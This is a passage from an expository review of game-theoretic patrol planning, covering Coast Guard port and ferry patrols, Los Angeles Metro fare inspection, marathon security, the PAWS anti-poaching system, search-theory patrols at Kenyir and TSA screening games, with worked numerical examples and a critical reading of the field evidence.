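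Quantal response makes the game harder to solve, because the defender's average payoff becomes a fraction with exponentials in both the numerator and the denominator. PROTECT's solver, PASAQ, tries a payoff r and checks whether any coverage can achieve at least r. It avoids the fraction by checking whether the numerator minus r times the denominator can be zero or more. If so, PASAQ raises r, and otherwise it lowers r, halving the remaining range each time.

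The remaining expression is a sum of curves, each depending on the coverage of only one target. PASAQ approximates each curve with short straight segments. This gives a problem with linear constraints and yes-or-no variables, like the one in DOBSS. Using more segments can bring the answer closer to the best possible one. Most programs for watched patrols have no such guarantee, because they multiply unknown probabilities together.

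The Coast Guard's experts ruled out attackers who choose targets blindly or perfectly, so the researchers considered values of λ from 0.5 to 4. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker at λ = 0.5 chooses almost blindly, and one at λ = 4 concentrates on a single target. The researchers chose 1.5 because a defender who plans for that value does best on average over the range. Shieh and colleagues call the choice of λ a complex issue that needs more work.

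An and colleagues tested the idea on volunteers, who chose one of eight gates, three of them guarded. The volunteers saw the payoffs and the probability of a guard at each gate, and won or lost ten cents a point. Forty people played against each strategy in each of seven versions of the game. The quantal response strategy earned the defender more than DOBSS's strategy in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in five. A strategy based on prospect theory, another model of how people misjudge risks, did significantly worse than quantal response in every version. Volunteers playing for small sums are an imperfect substitute for terrorists, but the results support the claim that people do not choose targets as DOBSS assumes.

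Shieh and colleagues also compared the two methods in simulations with Boston's payoffs. PASAQ's strategy did better than DOBSS's over the range of λ that they considered reasonable, partly because they had chosen PASAQ's λ of 1.5 for its average score over that range. In a more informative test, they simulated execution errors by changing each target's coverage by a random amount of up to 0.1 or 0.2, as might happen if other duties pulled a crew off patrol. PASAQ's strategy then did better at every λ they tested, including λ = 6. DOBSS leaves several targets tied for the defender's worst result, so an error is likely to leave one of them with less protection than planned. PASAQ usually has only one such target.

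Errors in the attacker's observations, by contrast, improved the defender's results under PASAQ, because an attacker who misjudges the coverage sometimes passes over the target where an attack would have hurt the defender most.

### What changed in Boston

The Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after PROTECT. Before PROTECT, the boats made many visits on the fifth day of the week and few on the second. They visited a valuable area more often than a less valuable one on some days and less often on others, although the areas' values did not change. With PROTECT, the drop on the second day disappeared, and the boats visited the more valuable areas consistently through the week. The published graphs omit the actual numbers of visits for security reasons. The patrol areas also changed in the same period, because PROTECT uses fewer, larger ones. The graphs are good evidence that the crews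 carried out the new schedules, but they cannot show whether an attacker would have noticed the change.

To judge deterrence, the Coast Guard set up an Adversarial Perspective Team of mock attackers, who assessed the port as people with ties to al-Qaeda might see it. The team concluded that the patrols deterred attackers more effectively after the PROTECT software was introduced than before. But the team had also given the boat crews better guidance on how to patrol, so its comparison reflects that guidance as well as the software.

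The same problem affects the reports from the water. Before PROTECT, there were no documented reports of illegal activity. Afterwards, crews reported some, with no more boats than before. Companies in the port said that "the Coast Guard seems to be everywhere, all the time." Shieh and colleagues credit both PROTECT and the new guidance. The increase in documented activity may also reflect better reporting.

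Users who looked at the schedules suspected errors. One asked why the boats kept returning to the same area. They did so because its value was about ten times that of the areas they rarely visited. Another noticed that in 60 days no patrol had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. Such gaps are expected in a fair lottery. If all 24 hours are equally likely, the chance that a particular hour never comes up in 60 draws is (23/24)⁶⁰, or about 8%, so on average nearly two hours will be missing. The researchers had to write a briefing for laymen on randomness and sampling.

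The Coast Guard considered the Boston system a success. The work won the 2012 Wagner Prize, which INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, gives for practical applications (*2012 Wagner Prize Winner*). According to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*, New York followed in early 2012, and the Coast Guard then decided to extend the system to Los Angeles and Long Beach. *PROTECT in the Ports of Boston, New York and Beyond* (2012), by Shieh, An and colleagues, describes New York as a much larger and more complicated port.

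### Flows instead of routes

PROTECT does not need to track time because its targets stay in place and its payoffs do not depend on when the boat comes. If the targets move, or their value changes through the day, the schedule has to record where the guard is at each moment. The usual tool is a *time-expanded graph*, a network whose points are pairs of place and time, such as "pier 3 at 9:20". A link joins two points if the guard can travel from one to the other in the time between them. Staying at a place is also a link, from that place at one time to the same place at the next.

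A guard's route is a path through this network. With 10 areas, 12 time points and 4 possible moves from each area, a guard can start in any area and then makes 11 moves, so there are 10 × 4¹¹ = 41,943,040 routes. A mixed strategy over whole routes needs a probability for each one.

But the network has only 10 × 4 × 11 = 440 links. The solver can use one unknown for each link, the probability that the guard travels along it, and treat these probabilities as a flow. Two kinds of condition are enough to make the flow match a real patrol:

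- the flows out of the 10 starting points add up to 1;
- at each of the 100 points between the first and last times, the flow in equals the flow out.

A guard can turn a flow back into a route by choosing each link in proportion to its flow. If a flow of 0.4 reaches a point and leaves as 0.3 on one link and 0.1 on another, a guard at that point takes the first link three times out of four. This rule is a Markov patrol policy that also depends on the time. Following it from start to finish reproduces every link's probability exactly, so a single guard can carry out any flow. ERASER, by contrast, sometimes calculated coverage for air marshals that could not be implemented.

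Flows are enough when the payoff depends only on the total probability of certain links. For example, if an attack takes a single moment, the solver only has to add up the flows on the links that protect the target at that moment. They are not enough when the payoff depends on what the guard did earlier on the same route.

A small example shows the difference. A guard is at A or B at the first time point, in the middle at the second, and at A or B at the third. Each of the four links has a flow of 1/2. Two very different lotteries produce these flows:

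| Lottery | Routes, each half the time | Chance of visiting A at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Return | A–middle–A and B–middle–B | 1/2 |
| Cross over | A–middle–B and B–middle–A | 1 |

Suppose an attack on A lasts the whole period and a single visit stops it. The lottery whose routes cross over stops every attack, while the one whose routes return stops only half. Both lotteries have the same flows, so no formula based on flows alone can be right for both. Adding up the probabilities of visits to A gives 1 in each case, which overstates the protection from the returning routes because it counts two visits on the same route as if they were on different ones.

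The solver can fix this by splitting the middle into two points, "middle, coming from A" and "middle, coming from B". The flows then record what the guard did earlier, like the labels in Regstar, but each extra piece of memory multiplies the number of links. PROTECT's payoffs have the same difficulty, because only the best activity at an area counts, so plain flows could not replace its list of patrols. Tambe, Jiang and colleagues, in *Computational Game Theory for Security*, name fare inspections and ferry escorts as two cases where flows work, and say that finding others is an open problem.

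### Escorting ferries

Ferries carry hundreds of passengers on published timetables, and an attacker could ram one with a boat full of explosives, as happened to the warship USS Cole and the French tanker Limburg. Fang and colleagues model the small armed boats that escort ferries such as the one between Manhattan and Staten Island. An escort can recognise an attacker only when he is very close to the ferry, so it protects every ferry within a certain distance and none beyond it.

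In the basic version, the ferries and escorts move along a line between two terminals. The attacker chooses a ferry and a moment to strike. The two sides' interests are opposed, and the value of a ferry can change during the crossing, since it may be easier to hit at the dock. With one escort, the attacker's expected payoff from ferry q at time t is

(1 − C · ω(q, t)) · U(q, t),

where U is his payoff from a successful attack, ω is the probability that the escort is near enough at that moment, and C is the chance that it then stops him. The defender wants to keep the highest value of this expression, over all ferries and all moments, as low as possible.

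The escort's routes are represented as a flow through a time-expanded graph. With N places and M time points, there can be up to Nᴹ routes but only about M · N² links. Limiting escorts to fixed places and times does not overstate the protection, because a boat can follow every route in the network, and crews cannot steer more precisely than that anyway. Limiting the attacker to the same time points could overstate it, because he could strike between them.

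Suppose two ferries leave opposite terminals, A and B, at the same time, and each takes ten minutes to cross 4 km. The escort protects ferries within 1 km of it. The network has two time points, the start and end of the crossing, and four links, which let the escort wait at A, wait at B, follow ferry 1 from A to B, or follow ferry 2 from B to A.

In one plan, the escort waits at A or at B with equal probability. In another, it follows one ferry or the other with equal probability. Both plans protect each ferry with probability one half at the start and at the end, so a program that checked only those two moments would rate them as equal. Under the first plan, however, the escort protects neither ferry between minutes 2.5 and 7.5.

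The solver that Fang and colleagues developed, CASS (Solver for Continuous Attacker Strategies), deals with this by *sub-interval analysis*. Between two time points, every boat moves at a constant speed, so a given link brings the escort within range of a given ferry for at most one unbroken stretch. CASS calculates when each stretch begins and ends, and these moments divide the interval into pieces. Within a piece, the links that protect the ferry stay the same. For ferry 1, there are five pieces:

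| Minutes | Links that protect ferry 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | Wait at A; follow ferry 1 |
| 2.5 to 3.75 | Follow ferry 1 |
| 3.75 to 6.25 | Follow ferry 1; follow ferry 2 |
| 6.25 to 7.5 | Follow ferry 1 |
| 7.5 to 10 | Wait at B; follow ferry 1 |

In the middle piece, the ferries are passing each other, so an escort with either one protects both. Coverage is constant within each piece and changes only at the boundaries between pieces. If the ferry's value changes at a steady rate within a piece, so does the attacker's expected payoff, which is therefore highest at one end of the piece. Although the attacker can choose among infinitely many moments, CASS has to check only the two ends of each piece, taking the limit from inside the piece. All the conditions are linear in the flows.

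In the example, an escort can protect a ferry between minutes 2.5 and 3.75 only by following it. The best plan is therefore to follow each ferry half the time, which makes the lowest coverage as high as possible. With a ferry value of 10 and C = 0.8, the attacker can then expect at most (1 − 0.8 · 0.5) · 10 = 6, compared with 10 if the escort waited at the terminals.

Using several escorts makes the program larger, because the chance of stopping an attack depends on how many are within range. The solver must then find the probability of each combination of moves. In the network with 440 links, two boats have 100 combinations of positions and 16 combinations of moves from each, over 11 steps, which gives 17,600 unknowns.

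Many flows can be equally good against an attacker who can strike at any moment but differ in quality against one limited to certain times. Fang and colleagues propose two ways of choosing among them, one that adjusts whole routes and one that adjusts flows. Adjusting flows was faster in their experiments, but adjusting routes produced more robust patrols.

The Coast Guard has used CASS since April 2013. According to Perrault and colleagues, it has protected ferries in New York, Boston and Houston. The model assumes that ferries keep to their timetable. The researchers consider this a good approximation because delays rarely exceed a few minutes.

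### Ticket inspectors and interrupted patrols

Riders on the Los Angeles Metro had to buy a ticket, but at many stations no gate stopped them from boarding without one. Officers patrolled the system, checking tickets and fining riders who had none. In *Game Theory for Security* (2012), Tambe and An describe TRUSTS (Tactical Randomization for Urban Security in Transit Systems), which models these inspections as a game. The officers choose routes to deter fare evasion and so maximise revenue, and each rider decides whether to buy a ticket.

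A rider who wants to save money compares the price of a ticket with the fine he can expect. If a ticket costs $2 and the fine is $100, evasion is cheaper on average when the chance of an inspection is below 2%. Suppose the chance is 0.5% on each stretch between stations. The total is about 1.5% on a trip of three stretches, so the rider saves money by not paying, but about 2.5% on a trip of five, where he does better to buy a ticket. A day ticket is worth buying if it costs less than the expected fines for all of the day's trips.

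The inspectors' routes form a flow through a time-expanded graph whose points are stations at particular times and whose links are train rides or periods spent at a station. A train is easier to protect than a ferry because inspectors and riders move together, so the model can treat the train as if it stood still. Adding up the chances of inspection on each stretch of a trip is accurate if riders rarely meet the same inspectors on more than one stretch. If inspectors stay in a carriage for several stops, the sum counts them more than once and overstates the rider's chance of being inspected.

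When officers tried the first schedules, late trains, arrests, lost travellers and people needing medical help constantly kept them from following the plan. The patrols depended on catching particular trains, so after the first missed train the rest of the schedule was useless. If a patrol has ten steps and each has a 10% chance of a delay, the officers will complete it as written only about 35% of the time.

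The group therefore rebuilt the model as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to plan a series of decisions whose outcomes are uncertain. The solution is a rule that gives the officers' next move from any station at any time, even if they are there only because of a delay, rather than a fixed list of trains. Tambe and colleagues report that officers carried the schedules on smartphones, which updated them automatically after an interruption.

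Flows still work in such a model, but each unknown is now the probability that the officers are at a certain point and attempt a certain move. Suppose the flow for an attempt to board the 9:05 train is 0.4, and the officers miss one train in ten. Then 0.36 arrives at the next station and 0.04 remains on the platform until the next time point. The chance of a delay is a known number, so the conditions remain linear. The network with 440 links would still have 440 unknowns, one for each attempted move, but someone has to estimate how often delays happen.

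Delle Fave and colleagues published the field trial of this version in 2014. Perrault and colleagues describe it as an A/B test, a direct comparison of two methods under real conditions, that ran for 21 days on the Los Angeles subway in 2013. Patrols based on the game produced significantly more captures, warnings and violations than the existing method.

This is stronger evidence than the figures from Los Angeles airport or Boston, where new software arrived together with other changes. Fare evasion, unlike terrorist attacks, is common enough to count within a few weeks. But the trial measured how many offenders the officers found, whereas the game was meant to deter fare evasion. If riders had learned the new pattern and started to buy tickets, officers would have found fewer offenders. Three weeks is also a short time for riders to learn how often inspections happen, which the model assumes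 they know.

### Moving guards during a marathon

A few researchers modeled moving patrols at public events, where the value of each place changes by the hour. *Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation for Protecting Large Public Events*, by Yin, An and Jain, uses the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing as its example. As the race goes on, the crowd thins near the start and grows near the finish, so police teams should move along the course. In the paper's model, the police and the attacker can both act at any moment.

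The researchers look for the single plan with the smallest worst-case loss, rather than having the defender choose among plans by lottery, because a marathon takes place once a year and an attacker has little chance to learn how often the police choose each plan. The calculation assumes that the attacker strikes at the best place and time for him, so the result holds even if he sees where the teams are.

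In their model, each extra team at a place reduces the chance of a successful attack by the same factor. Suppose that factor is 1/2 and there are three teams. The start of the course is worth 32 at first and falls steadily to 4, while the finish rises from 4 to 32. All three teams begin at the start. The first should move to the finish when the start, with one team fewer, would be as attractive to the attacker as the finish is before the move, which happens 11% of the way through the event. The second team should move at the halfway point and the third at 89%.

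One algorithm, SCOUT-A, assumes that moving takes no time and finds such moments by tracking where the value curves cross. Another, SCOUT-C, includes travel time, during which a team protects nothing. In the researchers' experiments, both did better than simple strategies that police had used at earlier events.

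## Ranger patrols against poaching, 2014 to 2026

Poachers are active all year, whereas attacks on ferries and marathons are so rare that the police and the Coast Guard have almost no cases to learn from. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda remove more than a thousand wire snares a year and record where they found them. Guards are also much scarcer in the park than at an airport. At one point it had 60 rangers for almost 4,000 square kilometres.

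An and Tambe use the term *green security games* for models of poaching, illegal logging and illegal fishing. An airport or port game ends with a single attack, and until then the agency can keep the same mixed strategy for months. In a green security game, many poachers are active at once and the game continues after each snare, so rangers can study the latest records and plan the next round. A poacher has less to lose than a terrorist, so he plans less carefully and watches the patrols less closely. He still plans more than an opportunist such as a pickpocket, because a trip deep into a forest is dangerous. The value of a place also changes as animals move.

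The same conditions hold at sea, and the US Coast Guard has tested a decision aid of this kind for protecting fisheries. Haskell and colleagues published a method for it, COmPASS, in 2014. The group's main project on land was PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), also proposed in 2014.

### A route across the water

The first version of PAWS divided a park into square cells and treated each cell as a target whose value to the poacher depended on how many animals lived there. Every few months, the program was meant to take in the latest poaching records and solve a new game.

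The model of the poacher is a variant of the quantal response model in PROTECT. It replaces his expected payoff from cell i with a weighted sum,

score(i) = w₁ · c(i) + w₂ · R(i) + w₃ · P(i),

where c is the coverage probability, R is his reward if no ranger protects the cell and P is his penalty if one does. The chance that he picks a cell is proportional to e raised to its score. The weights can be estimated from records of past poaching. Suppose that w₁ is −4, w₂ is 0.5 and the penalty is the same everywhere. A cell with a reward of 8 and coverage of 1/2 then scores −2 + 4 = 2, apart from the penalty. An unguarded cell with a reward of 4 also scores 2, so poachers choose the two equally often.

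Rangers first tried the program's routes for three days in spring 2014, in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. One route crossed a body of water, and the rangers had to walk around it. In November, a team in a Malaysian forest tried the program for four days with two conservation organisations, Panthera and Rimba. The program's route went north up a slope that was extremely hard to climb, so the team went northwest, where the ground rose more gently. *Deploying PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the researchers had not anticipated how serious a problem terrain would be.

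The first version also had the same fault as ERASER had with air marshals, because it calculated coverage for each cell without checking that any set of walks could produce it. Fang and colleagues give an example with four cells and a base camp in cell 1, where each of the three possible routes covers cell 1 and one other cell. The program might assign coverage of 0.8 to cell 1 and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 to the others. But covering the other cells that much would require coverage of at least 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.2 in cell 1, which is impossible.

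### Ridges and streams as streets

The Malaysian version of PAWS plans routes on what the researchers call a virtual street map. Tigers and other large mammals travel along ridges and streams, poachers follow them there, and rangers find these lines easier to walk than open slopes. The program builds the map in three steps:

1. It divides each one-kilometre cell into squares of 50 metres and marks which are easy to reach, such as those on ridges or old patrol tracks, and which are impassable, such as those in lakes.
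2. It chooses access points, mostly where easy ground crosses the boundary between two cells. Base camps and mountaintops are access points too.
3. It connects the access points within each cell by the path that takes the least effort.

The program measures effort as the equivalent distance on flat ground. On gentle slopes, each kilometre of ascent counts as eight extra kilometres of walking. A three-kilometre path that climbs 250 metres therefore counts as five kilometres, half of the ten that a team may walk in a day. The program uses a different formula for steep slopes, excludes slopes above 30 degrees, and counts extra distance for paths that leave the ridges and streams.

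A pure strategy is a route that starts at the base camp, follows the street map and returns to the camp within the ten-kilometre limit. A route protects a cell if it passes through enough of the cell, for example the part that holds half the cell's animals. As in PROTECT, the order and timing of the visits do not matter.

From one camp, a team could reach about 23 cells containing some 9,000 of the small squares. The street map reduces these to 194 access points, but still allows about 10¹² routes. PAWS deals with them in a loop:

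1. It calculates the best coverage of the cells while ignoring the routes.
2. It looks for a lottery over routes that produces this coverage, starting with a few routes and adding others as they are needed.
3. If it finds such a lottery, it stops. If none exists, it identifies a condition that the coverage breaks and returns to the first step with that condition added. In the four-cell example, the condition is that the coverage of cell 1 must be at least the total for the other three.

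Adding routes one at a time is strategy generation, as in ASPEN, but finding the next route is harder here. ASPEN could treat this step as a flow problem, whereas PAWS has to find a round trip of limited length that collects as much value as possible. Crossing the same cell twice adds nothing, so the program has to track which cells the route has already crossed. It builds many routes by choosing each next access point at random, favouring those that add more value per kilometre, and turns back when the length limit requires it. It then keeps the best of these routes, which is usually good but not guaranteed to be the best possible.

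### Planning with uncertain animal numbers

Nobody knows exactly how many tigers use a given ridge, and the number changes with the seasons, so PAWS gives each cell's value as a range, which is narrower where rangers have patrolled more often. It then chooses the coverage with the smallest *maximum regret*. Regret is the extra loss under the chosen coverage compared with the coverage that would have been best if the true values had been known.

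A made-up example with two cells and one ranger team shows the effect. Cell A is worth 5 to a poacher, and cell B is worth anything from 1 to 9. The poacher gets nothing from a guarded cell, and the rangers lose whatever he gains. To keep the arithmetic simple, he always picks the cell that is better for him.

| Plan | Share of patrols in A | Regret if B is worth 1 | Regret if B is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
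| Assume B is worth 9 | 36% | 2.38 | 0 |
| Assume B is worth 5 | 50% | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Minimise the maximum regret | 53% | 1.53 | 1.53 |

Planning for the highest value cell B could have leaves cell A badly protected if B turns out to be nearly empty. Minimising regret balances the possible loss from overestimating B against the possible loss from underestimating it.

On the deployed patrols, three to seven people walked about nine kilometres a day for four or five days. PAWS usually gave about twelve routes a more than negligible probability, and the patrol planner decided how to use them. Walking with the teams led to further changes. *PAWS* (Fang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the project, explains that a team can return along the same ridge faster than it can walk a loop of equal length, because it has to record the signs only once. The program therefore limits working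 time as well as distance.

The 2017 version also lets the planner set how often a team should take an *explorative* route through ground it has rarely or never patrolled. Familiar routes are easier and require less experience, but if rangers use only those, poachers can move elsewhere.

| Patrols in Malaysia | Distance | Human signs per km | Animal signs per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PAWS patrols | 130 km | 0.86 | 0.41 |
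| Explorative parts of PAWS patrols | 20 km | 1.09 | 0.44 |
| Earlier patrols for a tiger survey | 625 km | 0.57 | 0.18 |

Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair, because the survey teams were not looking for poachers. The sample is also small, since 130 kilometres is 14 days of walking at the teams' average pace, or about three trips. The patrols do show that people could follow the new routes. Planners said that the most probable routes were close to those they would have chosen themselves, which suggests that the program saved them work more than it gave them new ideas.

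### From equilibrium to prediction

In Malaysia, PAWS still worked out how the poacher would respond to each plan, but in Uganda the group concentrated on predicting where poachers would strike next. Rangers there had years of records in SMART (Spatial Monitoring and Reporting Tool), free software for logging patrols. The first behavioural models only partly worked on data from Queen Elizabeth National Park, because the park had few recorded cases of poaching for its size and rangers often miss snares.

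*Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the method that followed. It divides a park into one-kilometre cells and the year into periods of two or three months. For each cell, the program receives about 20 features, such as slope, distance to the nearest river or village, and animal density, along with the distance rangers walked there in the previous period. The patrol distance is included because a recent patrol may have scared poachers away. The program learns from three years of records and predicts the next year.

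Patrol records are misleading in two ways. If rangers find a snare, someone certainly put it there, but if they find none, they may have missed one. An empty record is more reliable the farther they walked. The records are also uneven, since rangers patrol some areas often and others never. Poaching signs were also rare, appearing in 14.3% of the records from Murchison Falls, 4.7% of those from Queen Elizabeth and only 0.36% of those from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia.

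Because rangers can miss snares, the method trains 10 or 20 separate models and discards more of the doubtful records for each one. Suppose one model uses every record, another drops records where rangers found nothing after walking less than one kilometre, and a third raises that threshold to four kilometres. If rangers walked 500 metres in a cell and found nothing, only the first model uses the record, but if they found a snare, all three do. The final prediction is a weighted mixture of the models' predictions.

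Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that the program ranks a random cell with recorded poaching above a random cell without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1. Training on the filtered records raised the score by 0.10 on average. The version they preferred averaged 0.70 in Murchison Falls, 0.72 in Queen Elizabeth and 0.78 in Srepok, so it was useful but made many mistakes.

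Filtering cannot make up for places with no records, so the preferred version uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In Murchison Falls, the uncertainty was greatest in the southeast, where rangers had rarely gone because there are few large mammals and no nearby patrol posts. The uncertainty estimates from an alternative based on decision trees added little information because they rose and fell almost exactly with the predicted risk.

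The route planner then gives each cell the value

g · (1 − β · ν),

where g is the predicted chance of finding poaching with a given amount of walking, ν is the uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, and β is the planner's caution. With β = 1, a cell with a 30% chance and an uncertainty of 0.8 is worth 0.06, while one with a 25% chance and an uncertainty of 0.2 is worth 0.20. The planner sends rangers to the second. Their routes form a flow through a time-expanded graph, which works here because a cell's value depends only on the total distance walked there.

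Xu and colleagues report that this caution increases the detection of snares by 30% on average. They calculated that figure by comparing the cautious plan with an ordinary one using the formula above, rather than by counting snares. The cautious plan is designed to maximise that formula, so the comparison has the same weakness as ARMOR's scores. A plan that avoids uncertain cells also leaves them without records, which keeps them uncertain. Xu and colleagues note that planners could use the same estimates to send rangers to those cells on purpose.

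This version retains almost no game theory. It models a separate poacher for each cell, who decides only whether to set snares there. In the airport games, extra guards at one terminal made the others more attractive to attackers. Here, if a poacher responds to patrols by moving to the next valley, the plan accounts for the move only after rangers have found his snares there and the program has been retrained on the new records.

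The planner also now maximises the number of cells where rangers find poaching, so a patrol that deterred every poacher would score zero. The field trial on the Los Angeles Metro had the same problem.

### Testing the risk maps in the field

In the first test in Queen Elizabeth National Park, rangers spent a month patrolling two areas that the program rated as high-risk but they had rarely visited. They found three sets of snares, which Perrault and colleagues say was better than 91% of earlier months. Xu and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because the test had no control group. The number of rangers, the price of ivory or the weather may have changed since the earlier months.

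A second test avoided this problem by comparing places instead of periods. For eight months, rangers patrolled 27 areas that the program had rated high or low risk. They found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas.

Xu and colleagues then ran tests in Murchison Falls and Srepok with three levels of risk. They chose places that rangers had seldom patrolled, so that the program could not do well just by repeating old patrol patterns, and did not tell the rangers how each place was rated. In Srepok, rangers received the coordinates of fifteen blocks of nine square kilometres, five for each level. The table shows the number of patrolled cells where rangers found signs of poaching.

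| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 (33%) | 5 of 21 (24%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 (47%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 1 of 13 (8%) |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 (33%) | 5 of 40 (13%) | 0 of 36 (0%) |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 (32%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | none found |

The differences are statistically significant in both parks, but the evidence from Srepok is stronger because rangers there walked or rode similar distances at all three risk levels. In Murchison Falls, rangers walked about five kilometres in each high-risk cell and between two and two and a half in the others. Rangers find more snares when they walk more, so effort may explain part of the gap. Per 100 kilometres walked, they found poaching in about 9 high-risk cells, 10 medium-risk cells and 5 low-risk cells. This measure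 is slightly biased against high-risk cells, because a cell counts only once however many snares it contains.

Xu and colleagues take the extra walking in Murchison Falls as a sign that the program matches the rangers' own knowledge. If so, the rangers already knew part of what the map could show them. The gain may be clearest in places like Srepok, where 72 rangers patrol an area the size of Rhode Island by motorbike and now have evidence that they can spend less time in the low-risk blocks.

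During the first month in Srepok, the rangers also removed more than a thousand snares, compared with two or three hundred in an average month. This comparison over time has the same weakness as the first Ugandan test. The number of rangers in the sanctuary had more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, and snares may have built up for a long time in blocks that rangers had rarely patrolled.

These tests evaluated the predictions, while the rangers chose their own paths. A December 2019 test at the Huangnihe reserve in northeastern China also included computed routes. According to *Conservation tools*, a review of work by engineers and biologists, rangers found 42 snares, significantly more than on earlier patrols, which were again the basis for comparison.

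*Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2020) reports that by 2020 researchers had tested PAWS in Uganda, Cambodia, Malaysia and China. A partnership with SMART and Microsoft, which began in 2019, was meant to make PAWS available at the more than 800 protected areas that used SMART. Microsoft's undated fact sheet, *Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security (PAWS)*, presents a map of likely poaching sites as the main product. Rangers can follow the program's routes or use the map to plan their own, so a park can use the predictions without the security game.

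*Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) models whether poachers are present separately from whether rangers detect them, and uses the distance rangers walked on each visit. Rangers can miss poachers who are present, so several empty visits are better evidence of absence than one. If each visit has an even chance of finding signs when poachers are present, three visits in a row will all miss them one time in eight.

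*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) returns to a game model. It uses a diffusion model, the kind of program that generates images, to learn how poachers behave, and allows for some error in what it learns. It then looks for the patrol probabilities that give the best result in the worst case within that margin of error. The method resembles strategy generation, but it adds new poacher behaviours as well as new patrols. The researchers tested it on simulated data and real poaching records.

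### Search theory at Kenyir

Rob Pickles of Panthera, who co-authored the Malaysian PAWS papers, presents a different way to plan patrols in *Catching needles in haystacks* (2026). The method was developed over a decade in the Kenyir Core Area, 1,200 square kilometres of mountain forest in Malaysia that matters for the recovery of the Malayan tiger. The PAWS papers withhold the coordinates of their Malaysian site, so it may or may not be the same forest.

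The method uses search theory, the mathematics of looking for something hidden with limited effort, and does not calculate an equilibrium. It also uses crime scripts, which break an offence into the steps the offender has to take. The result is a network of patrol routes, ranked by how poachers use the terrain. A measure called *vigilance* tracks the time since each route was last patrolled. Rangers first walk these routes to find signs that a poaching team is in the forest, then search a smaller area along planned lines to find its camp.

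Pickles reports that the share of active incursions that rangers detected rose from 16% to 50%, and that their success rate in locating the camp rose from 20% to 56%. The second rate is higher than the first, so it presumably counts only incursions they had detected. If so, the share of all incursions in which rangers found the camp rose from about 3% (0.16 · 0.20) to 28% (0.50 · 0.56).

The number of patrol teams stayed the same, so extra teams cannot explain the higher detection rate, but other explanations remain. Rangers who know a forest better after ten years will find more in it. Jusoh (2026), in *Renjer Orang Asli lindungi khazanah hutan Kenyir*, reports that three of Panthera's 30 community rangers are Orang Asli, members of Malaysia's indigenous peoples, who work at Kenyir. Fewer incursions would also give rangers more time for each one. Detection rates are also hard to measure,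 because the total has to include incursions that rangers missed at the time, and any that never came to light would make the rate too high.

Patrol records are also a weak basis for judging deterrence. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data*, Dobson, Milner‐Gulland and colleagues (2018) simulated poachers and rangers to test the usual method, which plots detections per unit of patrol effort against effort, and found that it was not a reliable sign of deterrence. If patrols double and detections per kilometre fall by half, poachers may have given up, but they may also have moved, or poaching may have been declining anyway.

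A before-and-after comparison is still good evidence that something improved, and a rise from 3% to 28% is large. Showing that the new method caused the improvement would require comparing places with and without it at the same time. Kenyir could have introduced the method in one valley a year before the next. The blind tests in Uganda and Cambodia compared places at the same time, but they show only that the program can tell riskier places from safer ones. Pickles measures whether rangers find the poachers themselves, which is their goal.

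PAWS and Vigilance send rangers to similar places, since both start from the observation that poachers follow ridges and streams, but they treat time differently. During one round of the game, PAWS draws its routes from the same probabilities whether a team last walked a route yesterday or a month ago. Vigilance gives priority to the routes that have gone longest without a patrol. Which works better depends on how long poachers stay and whether they watch the rangers.

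| Length of the poachers' stay | On schedule, poachers arrive at random | On schedule, poachers arrive just after a patrol | Daily lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 10 days | 50% | 0% | 40% |

Regular patrols work better against poaching teams that camp for weeks, because random patrols sometimes leave long gaps. A regular schedule fails against poachers who make short visits and know when the rangers last passed, but random patrols still work. A park could combine the two by drawing routes at random, with better odds for those that have gone longest without a patrol. PAWS's predictions could also help rank the routes under either approach, so the two differ only in how they choose the next route.

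## Screening lines, border posts, alarms and drones since 2015

Agencies kept testing static allocation after patrol routes had come into use. Between 2016 and 2018 they tried it for airport passenger screening in the United States, night posts on Chile's border and traffic enforcement in Israel. Over the same period, researchers began to combine static allocation with mobile patrolling in models where fixed sensors, locks or hovering drones support a moving guard. They have tested these models only in calculations and simulations.

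### Which machine checks which passenger

The TSA screens about 800 million passengers a year, and for a long time it screened them all alike. Its Dynamic Aviation Risk Management Solution (DARMS) was a plan to vary screening according to each passenger's risk level, estimated from facts such as flight history, and how attractive the flight is to terrorists. Brown, Sinha and colleagues (2016) developed the *threat screening game* for this plan with the TSA and describe it in *One Size Does Not Fit All*.

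In the game, the agency decides how many passengers of each category, such as high-risk passengers on flight 1, go through each combination of machines. The attacker knows these proportions and chooses a flight, an hour and a method, such as a non-metallic explosive under his clothes, but he cannot choose his own risk level. Police can leave a terminal without a dog, but the TSA has to screen every passenger, so harmless travellers use up most of the machines' capacity.

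The chance of catching a given method of attack in a given passenger category is the average of the detection rates of the machine combinations, weighted by the share of the category that goes through each. Suppose a body scanner finds plastic explosives 80% of the time and a metal detector never does. Two flights with 100 passengers each leave in the same hour, and the scanner can take only 100 people. An undetected attack is worth 10 to the attacker on the first flight and 2 on the second, and a detected one is worth nothing. If the TSA scans half the passengers on each flight, the chance of detection is 0.4, so the attacker chooses the first flight and expects 10 · 0.6 = 6. If it scans everyone on the first flight and nobody on the second, he expects 10 · 0.2 = 2 from the first and 2 from the second, so his best result falls by two thirds. In the real game, the TSA has to allocate its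 machines against every method of attack at once.

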